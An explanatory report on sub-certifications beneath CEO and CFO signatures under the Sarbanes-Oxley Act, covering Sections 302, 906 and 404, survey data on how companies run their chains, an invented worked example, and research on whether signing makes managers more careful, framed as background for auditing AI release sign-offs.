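# Sub-certifications beneath a chief executive's signature: corporate practice since Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit of AI release sign-offs

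## What the chief executive signs, and what managers sign beneath

A sub-certification is a signed internal statement in which a manager vouches for one part of a company's accounts or public reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer, called the certifying officers, rely on these statements when they sign their own certifications, which US law has required since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The managers and specialists who sign beneath them are called sub-certifiers. All the sub-certifications that support one certification, however many layers there are, form a chain.

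Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after the scandals at Enron, Tyco and WorldCom. According to FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for officers preparing to sign, one aim was to stop chief executives from claiming afterwards that they had not known what was going on at their companies.

An AI model's release can be approved in the same way, with one executive relying on specialists who ran the tests and wrote up the risks. A release sign-off is a named person's recorded approval for a company to deploy a model. Auditors reviewing these sign-offs can draw on two decades of corporate experience with sub-certifications.

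### The certification that the law requires

Section 302 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, to make the two officers certify every annual and quarterly report. Congress allowed thirty days for the rule. The SEC had a head start, since it had proposed a certification of its own that June, and the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) took effect on August 29. Under that rule each officer certifies six things:

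1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would mislead. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important.)
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects.
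4. The certifying officers are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, have evaluated how well they work, and have given their conclusions in the report.
5. The officers have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee of all significant deficiencies in internal controls, and of any fraud, material or not, that involves management or other employees with a significant role in those controls.
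6. The officers have indicated in the report whether internal controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

To "fairly present" a company's finances, accounts must do more than follow the accounting rules. The SEC took Congress to mean that the financial information as a whole must give investors a materially accurate and complete picture, so an officer cannot rely on technical compliance if the picture misleads. Officers may not change the prescribed wording to reflect a doubt, because the SEC forbade even inconsequential changes. It also barred them from having someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

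Two of the six statements are qualified by the officer's knowledge. That qualification alone would leave a wide gap, because an officer who deliberately learned nothing could sign truthfully. The fourth statement closes much of this gap by having officers certify that they have built arrangements to bring material information to them. If the information never arrived, they would have to explain why.

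Congress had written only of "internal controls" at this point, an older term for controls over a company's financial reporting and its assets. The SEC coined the broader term "disclosure controls and procedures" to cover a company's arrangements for getting reportable information, financial or not, to the people who decide on disclosure, in time for them to decide. For example, a safety regulator's warning to a factory may belong in the quarterly report even if it never affects the company's accounts. The SEC can act against a company that neglects these arrangements even if the neglect did not lead to flawed disclosure.

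The timing of the evaluation has changed since 2002. The original rule required the officers to evaluate the arrangements within the 90 days before filing. The current rule, *Controls and procedures* in the eCFR (the government's continually updated online edition of federal regulations), requires management to evaluate them as of the end of each fiscal quarter, with the certifying officers taking part. Foreign companies do so once a year.

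The SEC prescribed no particular procedure for gathering and reviewing the information, and expected each company to develop one that suited its business. It recommended that companies set up a committee to consider whether information is material and to determine in good time what they must disclose. This disclosure committee reviews the company's filings before the certifying officers sign. The SEC suggested as members the controller (the head of accounting), the general counsel, the chief risk and investor relations officers, and people from the business units. The committee reports to senior management, and the certifying officers remain responsible.

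### The criminal certification and the yearly report on controls

Section 906 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, adds a shorter certification backed by criminal penalties. With each periodic report that contains financial statements, both officers must state in writing that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and that its information fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement isn't qualified by what the officer knows, but the offense requires knowledge. An officer who certifies a report while knowing that it falls short risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

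A false Section 302 certification leads to civil enforcement by the SEC and possibly, under the general antifraud provisions, to suits by investors. Under the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, each officer signs a separate Section 302 certification, while the two officers may share a single Section 906 certification. Officers may not sign either one by proxy.

Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the processes meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. Under the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, management must assess those processes every year and include the assessment in the annual report, and the firm that audits the accounts must attest to it. Congress later exempted smaller companies and "emerging growth" companies from the auditor's attestation, but not from management's assessment.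 Where attestation is required, the outside auditor uses its own evidence to examine management's conclusion. Neither Section 302 nor Section 906 requires such an outside check on what the officers or their managers sign.

### Two signatures for the work of thousands

These provisions make two people answer for the entries, estimates and omissions of everyone who contributes to the report, which at a large company means thousands of employees. Section 302 shows that Congress expected the officers to depend on these employees, since it requires the officers to certify that they have designed controls to ensure that material information is "made known to such officers by others within those entities". But the section doesn't specify who those others are or require them to sign anything, and it leaves the officers to work out how the information will reach them and how far to trust it.

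Sub-certification developed privately to fill that gap. On September 5, 2002, a week after the rule took effect, the law firm Dorsey suggested that officers consider getting "back-up certificates", similar to their own, from the main managers who had helped to prepare and review the report. But its lawyers thought such certificates were no substitute for carefully reviewing the report and meeting with the people behind it, and arguably added little protection if a company had done both and documented them. With or without certificates, they wrote, the officers should at least poll the same people at the meetings. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, proposed that the officers send a memo asking each contributor to review the report and the methods behind his or her part of it, and then hold a meeting to go through both. Its recommended steps did not include written certificates from the contributors.

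Signed sub-certifications spread anyway, partly because executives feared litigation. In *SOX 302 Certifications* (2007), Robert Zito, a partner at the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, described chief executives who worried that class action lawyers would exploit any technical error and who saw their subordinates' signatures as insurance. He called sub-certifications "the creature of attorneys, accountants and consultants" and wrote that they were becoming more detailed and complex every year. He argued that a manager's inaccurate sub-certification cannot be the basis for a Section 302 violation because the section binds only the certifying officers, though the manager may still be liable under other securities laws.

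Fifteen years later, the securities lawyer Dave Lynn wrote in *One More Anniversary* (2022) that the Act and the SEC's rules still did not require sub-certifications. Lynn had returned to the SEC in 2003, while companies were putting the Act into practice. He added that many companies had adopted sub-certifications, although the SEC had given no substantive guidance on their use. An auditor therefore has no official form to compare a sub-certification with. Each company decides whom to ask, what to ask them and how much room to leave for unwelcome answers, and the auditor has to read the form itself as evidence of those choices.

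### A specimen

The sub-certification below is invented. The controller of a manufacturing company's valves division signs it for the quarter that ended on June 30.

> I have read the division's accounts for the quarter and the passages about the division in the draft quarterly report. I have not reviewed any other division's figures. Based on my knowledge, the accounts record the division's sales and costs in the right quarter, and the draft report does not mislead readers by omitting anything about the division. For the stock at the Ohio plant, I rely on the count that the plant accountant signed on July 2. I did not attend the count. I have told the corporate controller of every weakness I know of in the division's controls, and of any fraud, large or small, by anyone with a significant role in them. My one exception is a $1.9 million invoice that a customer disputes. We have booked the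 whole sum as revenue, but I doubt that we will collect all of it.

The clause on review follows the opening of the officers' certification, but this controller vouches only for the part of the report she works on, while a certifying officer vouches for all of it. That fits FindLaw's advice to tailor each form to what the signer personally knows and is responsible for. The same guide suggests that specific facts may be more valuable than general conclusions, and the clause on knowledge has some of each. Its sentence about the right quarter is a conclusion, while the sentences about the Ohio count are facts that show exactly where the controller's own knowledge ends and the plant accountant's begins.

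The disclosure clause that managers sign requires them to inform the next person up, whereas the officers' version requires officers to inform the auditors and the audit committee. Officers rely on the managers' reports because they cannot pass on a weakness that nobody has told them about.

The last clause has no counterpart in what the chief executive signs. An exception is a problem, doubt or limit that a sub-certifier writes down when signing, and a clean signature has no exceptions or comments. The SEC fixed the wording of the officers' certification, so the officers cannot add "except for the disputed invoice" at the end. Before they sign, someone has to correct the revenue figure, disclose the dispute in the report, or judge the sum too small to matter.

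Suppose the company has twelve plants in four divisions, and its chain has three layers. The accountant at each plant signs for that plant. Each division controller signs for a division and relies on the plant accountants below. The corporate controller signs for the combined accounts and relies on the four division controllers. That makes seventeen sub-certifications. Above them, the chief executive and the chief financial officer sign the certification that the public sees.

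Information about the disputed invoice has to pass up through all of these levels. The accountant in Ohio may know that the customer returned half the valves. The division controller knows the amount and has doubts. The corporate controller sees one exception among four forms and must decide how much $1.9 million matters to the company as a whole. He may cut the revenue figure, take the matter to the disclosure committee or do nothing. His own sub-certification can be clean in any of these cases, and if the certifying officers read only that one, they cannot tell whether he resolved the doubt or just didn't pass it on.

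### Diligence or distance

Lawyers who advise on these chains see them partly as a way to make the people closest to the facts check them. The accountant in Ohio, unlike the chief executive, can count valves. Being asked to sign gives the accountant a reason to count carefully, and a space for exceptions provides a place to record doubts. Lynn holds that sub-certifications, used within a disciplined process, can reinforce a company's controls and promote a culture of compliance.

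Sub-certifications can also be seen as a way to move responsibility away from top executives. Lynn acknowledges that perception too, and FindLaw warns that responsibility may end up with someone else, or that no one will know who holds it. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted in Compliance Week, described officers who feel free to sign once they hold "a stack of subcertifications". Officers have a legal reason to want them, because prosecutors can convict an officer under Section 906 only by showing that the officer knew the report was wrong. Lynn points out that this is harder to show when subordinates had told the officer that the report was right. He adds that specific statements protect officers better than vague ones, so a company might draft a careful form for either reason.

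Both accounts can be true of the same company. The difference lies in what the division controller did before she signed. The signed forms look much the same whether she pulled the customer's letters, asked Ohio about the returns and argued for a lower revenue figure, or opened last quarter's form and changed the date.

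## How a company sets up and runs the chain

*Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, gives the fullest recent picture of how companies build and run their chains. EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body for corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, surveyed 102 companies, all but one of them publicly listed, in November and December 2025. Of these, 92% had employees complete sub-certifications every quarter.

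The respondents were all Society members, and companies that belong to such a body may run their chains more carefully than others. They described their procedures, but the survey did not test whether what anyone signed was true. EY sells advice on this process, so its recommendations warrant more caution than its counts. For comparison, *Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2018) summarizes an older Society survey with about 100 respondents.

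The chief accounting officer or controller sends the forms, tracks the replies and compiles the results at 57% of the companies in the 2025 survey, and the corporate secretary does so at 22% (some companies named more than one person). The controller knows the accounts and the closing calendar. A corporate secretary has the advantage of not having prepared the figures that the signers may object to.

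### Choosing the signers

A company can choose signers by rank or by who owns the controls. A control is a check built into a process, such as a second person's approval before a payment goes out, and its owner is the person responsible for making sure it works. Senior managers can speak for a whole area and order corrections, and there are few of them to follow up with, but they rarely perform the checks themselves. Control owners know whether the checks took place, but they may not see which problems matter to investors, and a large company has hundreds of control owners.

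Most companies tend to choose sub-certifiers by rank. In the 2025 survey, 71% collect sub-certifications from top executives other than the two certifying officers and 66% from senior vice presidents, while 50% collect them from control owners and only 9% from people at manager level. In the same survey, 37% said the choice varies or does not depend strictly on rank.

Donald Meiers, a lawyer quoted in Compliance Week, prefers a small group of sub-certifiers. He starts with five or six people beyond the certifying officers, asks who is critical to the filing, and looks for the one or two who will "tell it like it is, good or bad". He complained that companies too often demand signatures from people who lack the responsibility or the expertise to make the statements. In the same article, Jim DeLoach, a risk consultant, wanted the people who run each process to assess their own controls, because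 he thought most certification at the time created no real chain of responsibility. Deloitte's *Refocus your 302 certification programs lens* proposes sub-certifications for companies where business leads and control owners do not treat the controls as theirs. Deloitte, like EY, sells services in this field.

Companies can combine the two approaches in a layered chain, where control owners sign at the bottom and executives sign above them, but this makes the chain longer. Half of the companies in the 2025 survey have between 11 and 30 signers, and 25% have 51 or more. In the survey that Morrison summarized, 19% had more than 50, but each survey had about a hundred respondents, so the difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

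The facts that can enter the chain depend on which departments sign. Finance and accounting sign at 96% of companies, legal at 83% and the heads of business units at 81%. Tax, treasury, human resources and IT each sign at a little over 70%. Sales signs at only 18%, yet a salesperson's private promise to take goods back can determine whether the company may count a sale as revenue. The business-unit head who signs for the sales team may never hear of that promise. Internal audit signs at 59% of companies, which makes internal auditors less independent when they later test the chain.

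### What each signer vouches for

Some people sign for the whole report and others only for their own area. Both practices were common in the older survey, and 38% of its respondents used a single form that every member of the disclosure committee signed. Committee members have read the whole draft, and having them sign for all of it leaves no gaps between departments. But a treasurer who signs for the whole report also vouches for things she knows nothing about, such as the inventory count.

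Most published advice favors the narrower scope, and the checklist in the law firm BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023) likewise calls for forms tailored to the signer. Companies can divide responsibility by region, product line or function, as Stephen Poss suggested in Compliance Week, but a problem that involves two areas can then be missed. If a customer stops paying because a product is faulty, the credit department may see a quality problem and the quality department may see a debt, and both can sign without reporting it.

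A company can also divide the report itself. The sample policies in KnowledgeLeader's *Internal Disclosure Certification Process Policy* assign each section of the filing to a preparer, who draws up a checklist of procedures for it. Every passage then has a named person responsible for it, and a missing name is easy to spot. This works less well for omissions, because a fact left out of the draft has no section and therefore no preparer.

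The narrowest sub-certifications cover a single task. Under *2-42.2 Quarterly Certifications*, part of the US Postal Service's purchasing rules, managers of purchasing organizations certify each quarter that all necessary reports have gone to the disclosure committee on time. A central unit notifies the managers and collects their certifications, and the vice president for supply management reviews them and certifies in turn. An auditor can check a manager's certification against a log of what arrived and when, but the manager can sign it truthfully even if the reports were wrong.

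The Postal Service uses a layered roll-up, in which each level signs to the level above. The person who receives a form usually knows the business well enough to question it, and the people at the top have only a few forms to read. But each level can also soften or omit what the level below reported. Having everyone report directly to the center avoids that filtering, but it leaves the controller's office with a lot of local detail that it may not understand. A company can combine the two by passing signatures up through the layers and sending the center a copy of every exception in its original wording.

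### The questionnaire

In the 2025 survey, 68% of companies gave every signer the same form. The other 32% varied it, and more than half of those added a few tailored questions to a general questionnaire. In the older survey, about 48% used a single form. The 20-point gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, although different companies may have answered each survey. If the change is real, companies have moved toward a single form and away from what their lawyers recommend.

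Companies use one form for everyone because it makes the answers comparable, gives the legal department a single text to keep current, and lets software send it to everybody at once. But many questions will not apply to the person reading them, and someone who keeps answering "not applicable" may stop reading carefully and miss a question that does apply. The right questions also depend on the company's business. According to FindLaw, a company regulated by the Food and Drug Administration may need different sub-certifications from one that works mainly under Defense Department rules. A common core with a page of questions for each function meets most of these objections with modest extra work.

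The forms contain more declarations of compliance than questions of fact. At 85% of companies signers acknowledge that they complied with the internal controls in their area, and at 82% that they complied with the rules and regulations. Questions that could bring out something new are less common:

| Subject of the question | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Events after the end of the period that may affect the report | 58% |
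| Undisclosed issues with suppliers, customers or partners | 49% |
| Undisclosed dealings with related parties, such as a director's own firm | 41% |
| Developments that may harm the company's reputation | 24% |
| Staffing problems, such as high turnover | 10% |
| Use of AI in preparing the disclosure or the information behind it | 3% |

A manager can affirm general compliance without looking anything up, but it is harder to say without checking whether any large customer has returned goods since September 30. BCLP suggests a fresh inquiry into each item that the company must disclose, instead of marking up last year's form. FindLaw says a matter may need disclosure if a task force is working on it, the board has heard a report on it, or it keeps the managers awake at night. This rule of thumb would be easy to turn into questions.

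Signers also need to know what the questions mean. At 44% of companies, new sub-certifiers get a one-on-one orientation, and about as many companies have no formal introduction. Only 3% require recurring training. A manager who learned the form five years ago may therefore be applying an outdated understanding of "significant deficiency" without anyone noticing, as long as the form is returned on time.

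### Sending the forms and chasing the replies

Most companies (79%) send the forms after the reporting period ends. EY explains that signers can then consider the whole period, problems that came up while closing the books, and events shortly afterwards. But this leaves little time to fix anything. In *From SOX Burden to Strategic Value*, an article sponsored by his employer Deloitte, Strano argues for a steady certification routine throughout the quarter, because informal handoffs and inconsistent sub-certifications concentrate the pressure at the end, when few options remain. A company can get much of both benefits by circulating the questions before the period ends and collecting signatures afterwards.

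The legal filing deadline limits how long the chain can take. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a quarterly report is due 40 days after the quarter ends for larger companies (the SEC's "accelerated" and "large accelerated" filers) and 45 days for the rest. Companies most commonly give signers one to two weeks, or less than one week, to return the form.

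This calendar may change, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, due within the same 40 or 45 days. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Permit Public Companies To Report Semiannually* notes that officers would still have to certify the half-yearly report. A company that took the option would therefore run its chain twice a year instead of four times, and its mid-year signers would vouch for six months at once. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecasts final rules on the SEC's current proposals in early 2027.

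Software handles the whole process at 57% of companies and part of it at another 26%. EY recommends software because it considers spreadsheets and email slow and prone to error, and an auditor will value the record of who received and returned each form. HighBond's *Automating a SOX 302 certification program*, a software vendor's guide, describes a system in which the administrator assigns numbered controls to named people and chooses whether they answer all at once or in a fixed order. In a fixed order, the second person receives a request only after the first has certified, and the request refers to the control the first has just signed for. This suits a manager who relies on a subordinate's work, but it is a poor choice for two people who are supposed to judge the same control separately, because the second knows that the first has already signed.

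The same guide recommends setting up the program once and rolling it forward each quarter. This saves work, but it carries forward last quarter's questions and list of signers, including people who have since changed jobs.

When a form is late, 74% of companies follow up informally with the signer, and far fewer escalate automatically to the next level of management. In HighBond's example, the system checks every Monday for requests that have been idle for ten days, marks them critical and assigns them to a compliance team member. A request that reaches its tenth idle day on a Tuesday would not be flagged until the following Monday, its sixteenth idle day, which is too long for a company that has only forty days in all. Informal calls are faster, but they may leave no record of why the form was late. A signer may be late because they are busy or because they do not want to sign, and *One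 More Anniversary* advises companies to plan for refusals in advance.

### Vetting the exceptions

Many respondents to the 2025 survey said their process had never, or only rarely, identified a concern that needed further work. One commented that formal concerns are rare but that the process can prompt conversations or suggested edits to the draft report. The low number of exceptions could mean that managers settle problems before they sign, or that the forms do not prompt managers to report them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an auditor can try to do so by looking for corrections and wording changes made while the forms were circulating.

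Finance or accounting most often vets the concerns that arise, at 54% of companies, frequently with legal or compliance. Roughly a third of companies reported either no formal vetting process or "other", which EY's chart combines. Finance staff are best placed to tell whether a doubt about revenue has substance, but they also prepared the revenue figure, and at many companies the exception calls into question the work of the controller who runs the process. Bringing in legal or internal audit for exceptions about the accounts reduces that conflict of interest but adds a day or two.

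A company that vets an exception well keeps a record of its original wording, the evidence examined, the decision and who made it. Legal advice can discourage keeping such records. BCLP tells companies to consider whether and how to record the resolution of warning signs, because opponents in a lawsuit may obtain emails, even deleted ones. An auditor who finds an exception with no written resolution should therefore ask about it before assuming that nobody looked into it.

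### From the committees to the signature

Nearly every large company has a disclosure committee. In a 2024 survey by EY and the Society, 96% of public companies had one. Far fewer companies connect the committee closely to the sub-certification chain. In the 2025 survey, 44% of companies managed sub-certifications separately from the committee's work, 37% gave the committee a written summary and 1% gave it the detailed answers. At 26%, the committee could meet before the forms were complete. Such a committee can approve the draft report before hearing of a plant accountant's doubt about it.

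A summary saves the members from reading dozens of near-identical forms, but it also lets its writer decide which answers deserve attention. Attaching the full text of every exception solves most of that problem and adds at most a page at companies that seldom receive exceptions.

The audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor) hears something about the results at 62% of companies. At 29%, management reports only unusual results, at 27% it gives a high-level oral account, and at 12% it puts a written summary in the committee's papers. Reporting only unusual results saves the directors time, but a committee that hears nothing can't tell whether every form was clean or management judged the exceptions to be minor. BCLP recommends that the certifying officers meet the audit committee before signing to go through the procedures, the issues and the action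 taken, and that they have the discussion recorded in the minutes.

The officers have their own reading and questioning to do by then. The procedure laid out in Ropes & Gray (2002) included an internal review meeting and a meeting with the outside accountants. The internal meeting was to question closely the company's reserves, contingencies (possible losses such as lawsuits), timing of revenue, cash, and differences from the previous report. Signers will have answered the questionnaire days or weeks earlier, so BCLP advises companies to make a final check that nothing material has changed between the inquiry and the filing.

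### One quarter, day by day

This example adds seven heads of function to the seventeen sub-certifiers at the invented manufacturer with the valves division, for a total of 24 signers. The seven are the general counsel, the treasurer and the heads of tax, compliance, human resources, IT and investor relations. Signatures go up in layers, and the corporate controller's office receives a copy of every exception. The quarter ends on September 30, 2026, and the company has 40 days to file.

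| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mon, Sept 21 | The controller's office updates the list of signers and sends all 24 the questions, without asking for signatures yet. A new plant accountant in Georgia gets an hour's briefing. |
| Wed, Sept 30 | The quarter ends. |
| Tue, Oct 13 | The books are nearly closed. The twelve plant accountants receive their forms and their plants' figures, with replies due on Friday. |
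| Mon, Oct 19 | The last plant form arrives after a phone call. The division controllers and heads of function receive their forms and the draft report, and the division controllers also get their plants' replies. All are due on Friday. |
| Mon, Oct 26 | The head of tax, the only late signer, returns a clean form. The controller's office and the legal department start vetting two exceptions. |
| Wed, Oct 28 | The corporate controller signs the 24th form. The disclosure committee receives a summary with both exceptions in full. |
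| Fri, Oct 30 | The disclosure committee meets, with the chief executive and chief financial officer present. |
| Tue, Nov 3 | The two officers brief the audit committee. The outside auditor attends. |
| Wed, Nov 4 | All 24 signers state whether anything has changed since they signed. |
| Thu, Nov 5 | The officers sign and the company files. |
| Mon, Nov 9 | Legal deadline. |

The first exception concerns the $1.9 million invoice that a valves customer disputed last quarter. The customer has now offered $1.2 million, and the division controller writes that she does not expect to collect more. The vetting team reads the customer's letter, agrees with her, and takes $700,000 off revenue before the disclosure committee sees the draft. The summary still shows her exception, with the correction beside it.

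The second comes from the new accountant in Georgia. Some of his plant's stock is in a rented warehouse, and he relied on the warehouse owner's list instead of counting the stock. His division controller thought the list was good enough and signed without noting an exception. In a pure roll-up the matter would have ended there. Here the controller's office can read what the accountant wrote, so it sends someone to the warehouse on October 27 and finds that the count matches the list.

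By November 4 the plant accountants' signatures are almost three weeks old. Twenty-three of the 24 signers report no change. The other, the general counsel, signed on October 22, stating truthfully that he knew of no undisclosed lawsuit, but a supplier sued the company on November 2. He reports the suit, and the company adds a paragraph about it to the quarterly report the day before the officers sign.

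## Whether signing makes managers more careful

At the invented manufacturer, the plant accountant in Georgia wrote on his form that he had relied on a warehouse owner's list, and the company sent someone to count the stock. Without the form, he might have mentioned the list over the phone or said nothing. A sub-certification is worthwhile only if managers check or report things they would otherwise have left alone. Practitioners have argued since 2002 about how often that happens, mostly from experience. Few experiments address the question, and most concern other kinds of signatures.

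### The case for diligence

One argument is that people pay more attention to what they have to sign. Accounting professionals interviewed about the Act by the Journal of Accountancy all agreed that certification would force top management to become more engaged in financial reporting, though they did not expect the law to solve every problem. They were thinking of chief executives, who might otherwise barely read the quarterly report. A plant accountant already works with the figures every week, so signing would probably increase the accountant's attention less.

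David Richards, president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told Compliance Week that sub-certifications were a best practice because they formalize responsibility and "fix it with a specific individual for a defined process". They also record that this person is satisfied with how the company established that its controls are in place. Urton Anderson, an accounting professor quoted in the same article, had seen sophisticated systems that put responsibility with the managers, where he thought it belonged. He said that managers who find a control missing should fix it, because the company hired them to do that.

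A space for exceptions on the form also gives people a chance to raise doubts that seem too small or awkward for a special call to the boss. Jim DeLoach, a risk consultant who criticized most of the sub-certification chains he saw, still thought the Act's purpose was transparency, and that when a control fails, the person responsible for it should respond as he put it: "raise your hand". Management can then repair the control or find out whether another control makes up for it.

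The threat of punishment may also make signers careful. John Carney, a former securities fraud chief at the Justice Department, pointed out that lower-level employees had always been able to argue that they were only following orders. He thought the authorities were more likely to pursue an employee who had signed a false certification that others relied on.

### The case against

Several of the same practitioners doubted that companies were getting these benefits. Chris Hall, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, said companies commonly copied the officers' certification and sent it down the chain of command. A plant accountant who receives it must vouch for "disclosure controls and procedures" without learning which records to check. Stephen Poss criticized companies that hand out forms with terse orders to sign and return them. He wanted signers trained in how the form fits into the company's process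 and why others would rely on it. Few companies in EY's 2025 survey required such training regularly.

DeLoach objected that a chain of certifications is not a substantive source of evidence for management's yearly assessment of internal control under Section 404 unless the people who run each process have assessed their own controls.

Fear of liability can also make signers defensive. A manager who worries about prosecution may recheck the figures, or may avoid learning anything that would make a clean signature false. A written exception protects the manager, but the superior who receives it can no longer claim not to have known. A manager whose bonus depends on that superior therefore has a reason to raise the doubt orally or drop it.

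Poss also warned chief executives and chief financial officers that sub-certifications "are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge". Managers at every level of the chain face the same temptation to rely on the signatures below them. If a plant accountant misses half of the errors in the figures, and three reviewers in turn each catch half of the errors that reach them, one error in sixteen gets through. If the reviewers relax because someone below has already signed, and each catches only a tenth, more than a third get through. With a single reviewer who still caught half, only a quarter would get through.

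The two camps mostly agree on what a good chain of sub-certifications looks like. Richards and DeLoach both wanted particular people to vouch for particular processes. DeLoach thought most companies were not doing this effectively, and Richards acknowledged that many struggled. Neither gave figures in the article, and the rarity of exceptions in EY's survey does not establish how well the chains work.

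### A superior's signature and a subordinate's silence

In the experiment closest to this subject, *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) tested a possible harm of sub-certification. They examined what happens when an employee knows that a superior has committed fraud and the superior has signed a statement that there is none. This matters because employees are often the ones who know about a fraud and can describe it.

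The researchers hypothesized that a superior's false sub-certification would make subordinates feel less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, and therefore less inclined to report it. They also expected employees to be less inclined to report fraud that came to light only after the company had filed its reports with the SEC, because employees would expect management to be less responsive about investigating it.

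To test both ideas they varied two facts, which produced four versions of the situation:

| | Fraud discovered before filing | Fraud discovered after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Superior signed a sub-certification | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| No sub-certification | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Each participant took part in only one version. The researchers measured how responsible participants felt for reporting, how responsive they expected management to be, and how strongly they intended to report.

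As hypothesized, participants felt less personal responsibility and were less inclined to report the fraud when the superior had signed. The hypothesis about timing was not supported, because discovering the fraud before rather than after the filing changed neither the responsiveness participants expected nor their intention to report. The abstract does not give the number or background of the participants or the size of the effects, so the drop in willingness to report could be large or slight, and the sample may have been too small to detect an effect of timing.

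In a supplementary analysis, Lowe and colleagues found that felt responsibility "partially mediates" the effect of the signature. This means that part of the effect runs through responsibility and part does not:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of the signature on felt responsibility × effect of felt responsibility on intention)

For example, suppose a superior's signature lowers felt responsibility by one point on a scale, and each point of responsibility raises intention by 0.6 points. If intention falls by a full point, responsibility accounts for 0.6 of the fall, and something else, such as fear of contradicting a signed document, accounts for the other 0.4. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the main result because the researchers chose who read about a signature but only measured how responsible people felt. A participant's general timidity might lower both responsibility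 and intention.

The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, as most research on whistleblowing does. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021), in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report wrongdoing. Of these, 117 used a specific hypothetical scenario, 70 covered general views, and only 30 dealt with past events. The reviewers defend studying intentions because whistleblowing is rare and intention is the closest thing to the act. But an employee who accuses a real boss risks losing their job, and people answering a questionnaire may want to appear braver than they are. If two groups exaggerate equally, this matters less for comparing them than for estimating the overall level of reporting.

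In a layered chain, the subordinate usually signs too. If the valves division's controller hides a theft and signs without disclosing it, the plant accountant who knows about it must also sign a form with a question about fraud. His signature might restore some of the responsibility that her signature takes away. Lowe and colleagues varied only whether the transgressor signed, so their result applies most directly to employees below the lowest signing layer, who may know about wrongdoing but don't sign.

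Lowe and colleagues did not examine whether having to sign would have deterred the superior from committing the fraud. A chain of sub-certifications could deter some fraud and still leave more of it hidden. Suppose that 100 managers would commit fraud without a chain, and that subordinates would report half of them, leaving 50 frauds hidden. If signing deters ten of the managers but cuts the reporting rate to 40%, 54 of the remaining 90 frauds stay hidden. Lowe and colleagues do not call for abolishing sub-certifications, but suggest that audit committees and senior executives weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. An inexpensive precaution would be to tell all employees, including those who sign nothing, that a superior's signature does not relieve them of the duty to report.

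### Signers' fear of liability

The Association for Financial Professionals, a trade group, surveyed people in corporate finance about sub-certification in June 2003, less than a year after the SEC's rule took effect. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data* (2003), companies had asked about a third of the respondents to sign. Of those, nearly 80% were highly or moderately concerned about their liability, and 23% had sought a lawyer's advice.

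Reports of the survey disagree on its basic numbers. *Regulatory briefs*, a news item on Risk.net, gives 425 respondents and says that companies had asked nearly a third of them to sign. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) gives 555 respondents and says that over two-thirds had to certify. Someone may have confused those who had to sign with those who did not, but that would not explain the different totals. About a third is the safer figure, since two of the three reports agree on it. It would mean that the finding about liability rests on some 140 people.

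Among the signers, 21% consulted the company's lawyer and only 2%, or about three people, consulted their own. A company's lawyer acts for the company, whose interests may differ from those of an employee who signed a certification that turns out to be false. Although the signers were worried, few did anything that would protect them personally.

PLANSPONSOR lists what managers had to vouch for, including specific account balances, specific disclosures, the adequacy of controls in their own department and compliance with the company's code of conduct. A worried treasurer can recheck an account balance against the bank's records. Rechecking a whole department's compliance with a code of conduct is much harder, so worry there is more likely to produce cautious wording. The reported figures cover concern and legal advice but not whether anyone rechecked the records before signing, so they don't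 show whether worry made managers more careful. They also date from the first year of the practice, when nobody knew how the authorities would treat false sub-certifications.

### Experiments on signatures and honesty

A larger body of research examines whether signing a statement makes people more honest, but its best-known result turned out to be unreliable. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Its explanation was that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have a chance to cheat.

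Their paper reported two laboratory experiments and a field study. In the experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings from a task and their travel expenses on a tax form, and the researchers paid them accordingly. The declaration resembled a sub-certification, since signers affirmed that the return was correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. In the field study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. In all three studies, people who signed at the top appeared more honest.

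Governments put the idea into practice, but later experiments did not support it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, with 5,794 participants in all, that found no benefit from signing first. All five researchers from the 2012 paper took part. The sixth study repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The 2012 experiment had produced a difference of about one standard deviation in the performance people reported, which is very large for a change in the layout of a form. In the repetition, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

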